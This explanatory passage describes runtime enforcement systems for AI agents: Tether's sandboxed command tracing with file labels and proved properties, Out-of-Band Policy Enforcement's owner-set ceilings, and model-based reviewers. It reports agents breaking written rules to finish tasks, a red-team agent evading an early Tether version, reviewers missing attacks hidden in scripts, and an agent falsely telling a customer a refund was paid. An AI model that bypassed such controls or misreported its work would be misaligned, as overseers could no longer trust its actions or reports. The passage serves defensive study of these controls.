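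A refund call includes the order and the amount, so the enforcement point can check it before it runs. Coding agents also run commands whose effects are harder to predict, because a short command can start a script that changes many files. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) solves this by running each command in a disposable layer on top of the computer's files.

Tether records which files the command reads and writes, and holds its network requests. It translates these events into 11 basic actions, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise, it discards them. It forwards a network request only if the policy allows everything the command has done so far.

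The policy also keeps state between commands by labelling each file. Suppose an agent is allowed to upload `report.txt`, which contains nothing confidential, and then copies a confidential inventory into it. The copying gives `report.txt` the label "sensitive", so Tether refuses the next upload even though the command is the same as before. The label also carries over when the data is copied through several other files.

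Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties of it, including that no sequence of allowed actions can bring a file labelled "secret" into the model's input, provided no secret data was there at the start. The proofs depend on Tether having translated the command's behaviour correctly. The researchers tested the translation separately, partly by telling an agent to break the rules. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third.

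The researchers tested Tether by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs, but also blocked an action in 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited protected files without being asked to, so some users might have welcomed the interruption. A recorded agent can't respond to a refusal, so the test doesn't show how many tasks would have succeeded. The paper gives no figure for the delay Tether adds, but reports that the tool that traced the commands slowed the experiments considerably.

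The perfect result covers only runs whose actions Tether can model. It leaves out background processes and database queries, which Tether can block but not yet follow in detail, and attacks that depend on the meaning of content, such as harmful code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require judging such content. The researchers also refined the policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones, so false alarms could be more common on new tasks.

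### Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement: a ceiling set by the owner

Millstone and colleagues focus on who may set the limits. In their system, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, the data's owner writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do. A developer can add a policy for a particular agent, but it can only restrict that agent further.

Suppose the shop's finance department allows refunds of up to $100 and lets agents see an order's price, delivery date and payment method. The refund agent's developers set a limit of $50 and list the price, delivery date and home address. The system combines the two policies by taking the lower limit and the fields that both allow:

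refund limit = min($100, $50) = $50

visible fields = {price, date, payment method} ∩ {price, date, address} = {price, date}

If the developers set the limit to $500 by mistake, the agent could still refund no more than $100. Progent ranks policies in a similar way. Its rules apply to the agent's calls, while Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement also controls the data those calls return.

The researchers tested it with four models on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. A run counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change took place. With six written rules in the prompt and no enforcement, 57.6% of runs failed, compared with 0.2% when enforcement was added. Some groups of related tasks were larger than others, and giving each group equal weight reduces the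 improvement to 41.2 percentage points.

The written rules mainly affected the final answer. They reduced the share of answers containing an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of runs, compared with 55.1% without the rules.

Enforcement lowered the share of completed tasks from 79.1% to 60.9%. Without enforcement, the agents had often completed tasks by breaking the rules. The share of runs that finished permitted work without a failure or a disclosure rose from 22.0% to 58.9%, as judged by a language model. Twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something the policy refused or held for approval, so we can infer little about ordinary work from the drop in completed tasks. The system makes no extra model calls, but the researchers didn't measure how much delay it adds.

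One fault in the test shows why a service should fail closed, refusing any request it can't process safely. In 116 of the main runs, the simulated service couldn't process a filter that combined the agent's request with the policy's restriction. It used another filter instead of refusing, and in 65 cases that filter was too broad. Leaving out these runs reduces the improvement from 41.2 points to 40.5.

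### Fixed rules and model-based reviewers

A fixed rule gives the same decision whenever the call and the relevant facts are the same. If it wrongly allows a refund, a developer can find the cause, correct the rule and confirm that the same refund now fails. A model-based reviewer, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, can give different verdicts on the same action, but it can also catch problems that no rule covers. For example, if five customers claim for broken headphones with the same photo, a reviewer that sees all five claims might flag them even though the shop's policy doesn't mention photos.

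Sistla and colleagues tested the auto-mode reviewer, using Claude Sonnet 5, on Tether's test runs. With its default instructions, the reviewer caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and flagged 9.7% of the harmless ones. When they added Tether's policy to the instructions, false alarms fell to 3.5%, below Tether's 4.7%, but the share of harmful runs caught also fell, to 89.2%. The reviewer missed attacks hidden in scripts because it was given the command but not what the script did.

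The comparison is biased towards fixed rules, because the researchers had already removed the runs that such rules can't judge. On those runs, Tether would miss attacks that a model might recognise. The results support using fixed rules for limits that someone can state exactly, such as the $50 threshold, and a reviewer for the rest.

A reviewer also has to act in time. Millstone and colleagues tested one that read only the agent's messages, and only after the tools had run. It could withhold an answer, but it couldn't remove data from the model's input or reverse a change. With the same agent model, 58.6% of runs failed under this reviewer and none failed under enforcement. The reviewer also needed 930 extra model calls.

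Using both kinds of check catches more harm but blocks more harmless work. If Tether and the default reviewer could each block a run, together they would block between 9.7% and 14.4% of the harmless runs, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. Sistla and colleagues point out that even a low rate of false alarms is a burden when real attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a system with Tether's rates would raise about 47 false alarms for every correct alarm. An employee who sees that many false alarms may start approving everything.

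### Permitted refunds that are still wrong

An enforcement point can apply every rule correctly and still allow a wrong refund, for example to a customer who falsely claims that their headphones are broken. The refund limits can't detect the lie, but they do cap the loss.

Enforcement also can't make the agent do its job, since an agent that pays no refunds stays within any refund limit. Sistla and colleagues note that a monitor like Tether can stop a forbidden action but can't ensure that a required one eventually happens. The shop therefore needs a separate check for overdue refunds, such as a daily list of claims the agent accepted that have no refund in the payment records.

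Refusals can cause problems. If the agent has no other way to finish the task, the customer waits until an employee takes over. The model may also generate a message telling the customer that the money is on its way after the enforcement point has refused the refund, because a rule about payments doesn't apply to messages. The shop could prevent this by having ordinary code send the confirmation only after the payment service reports that it has paid.
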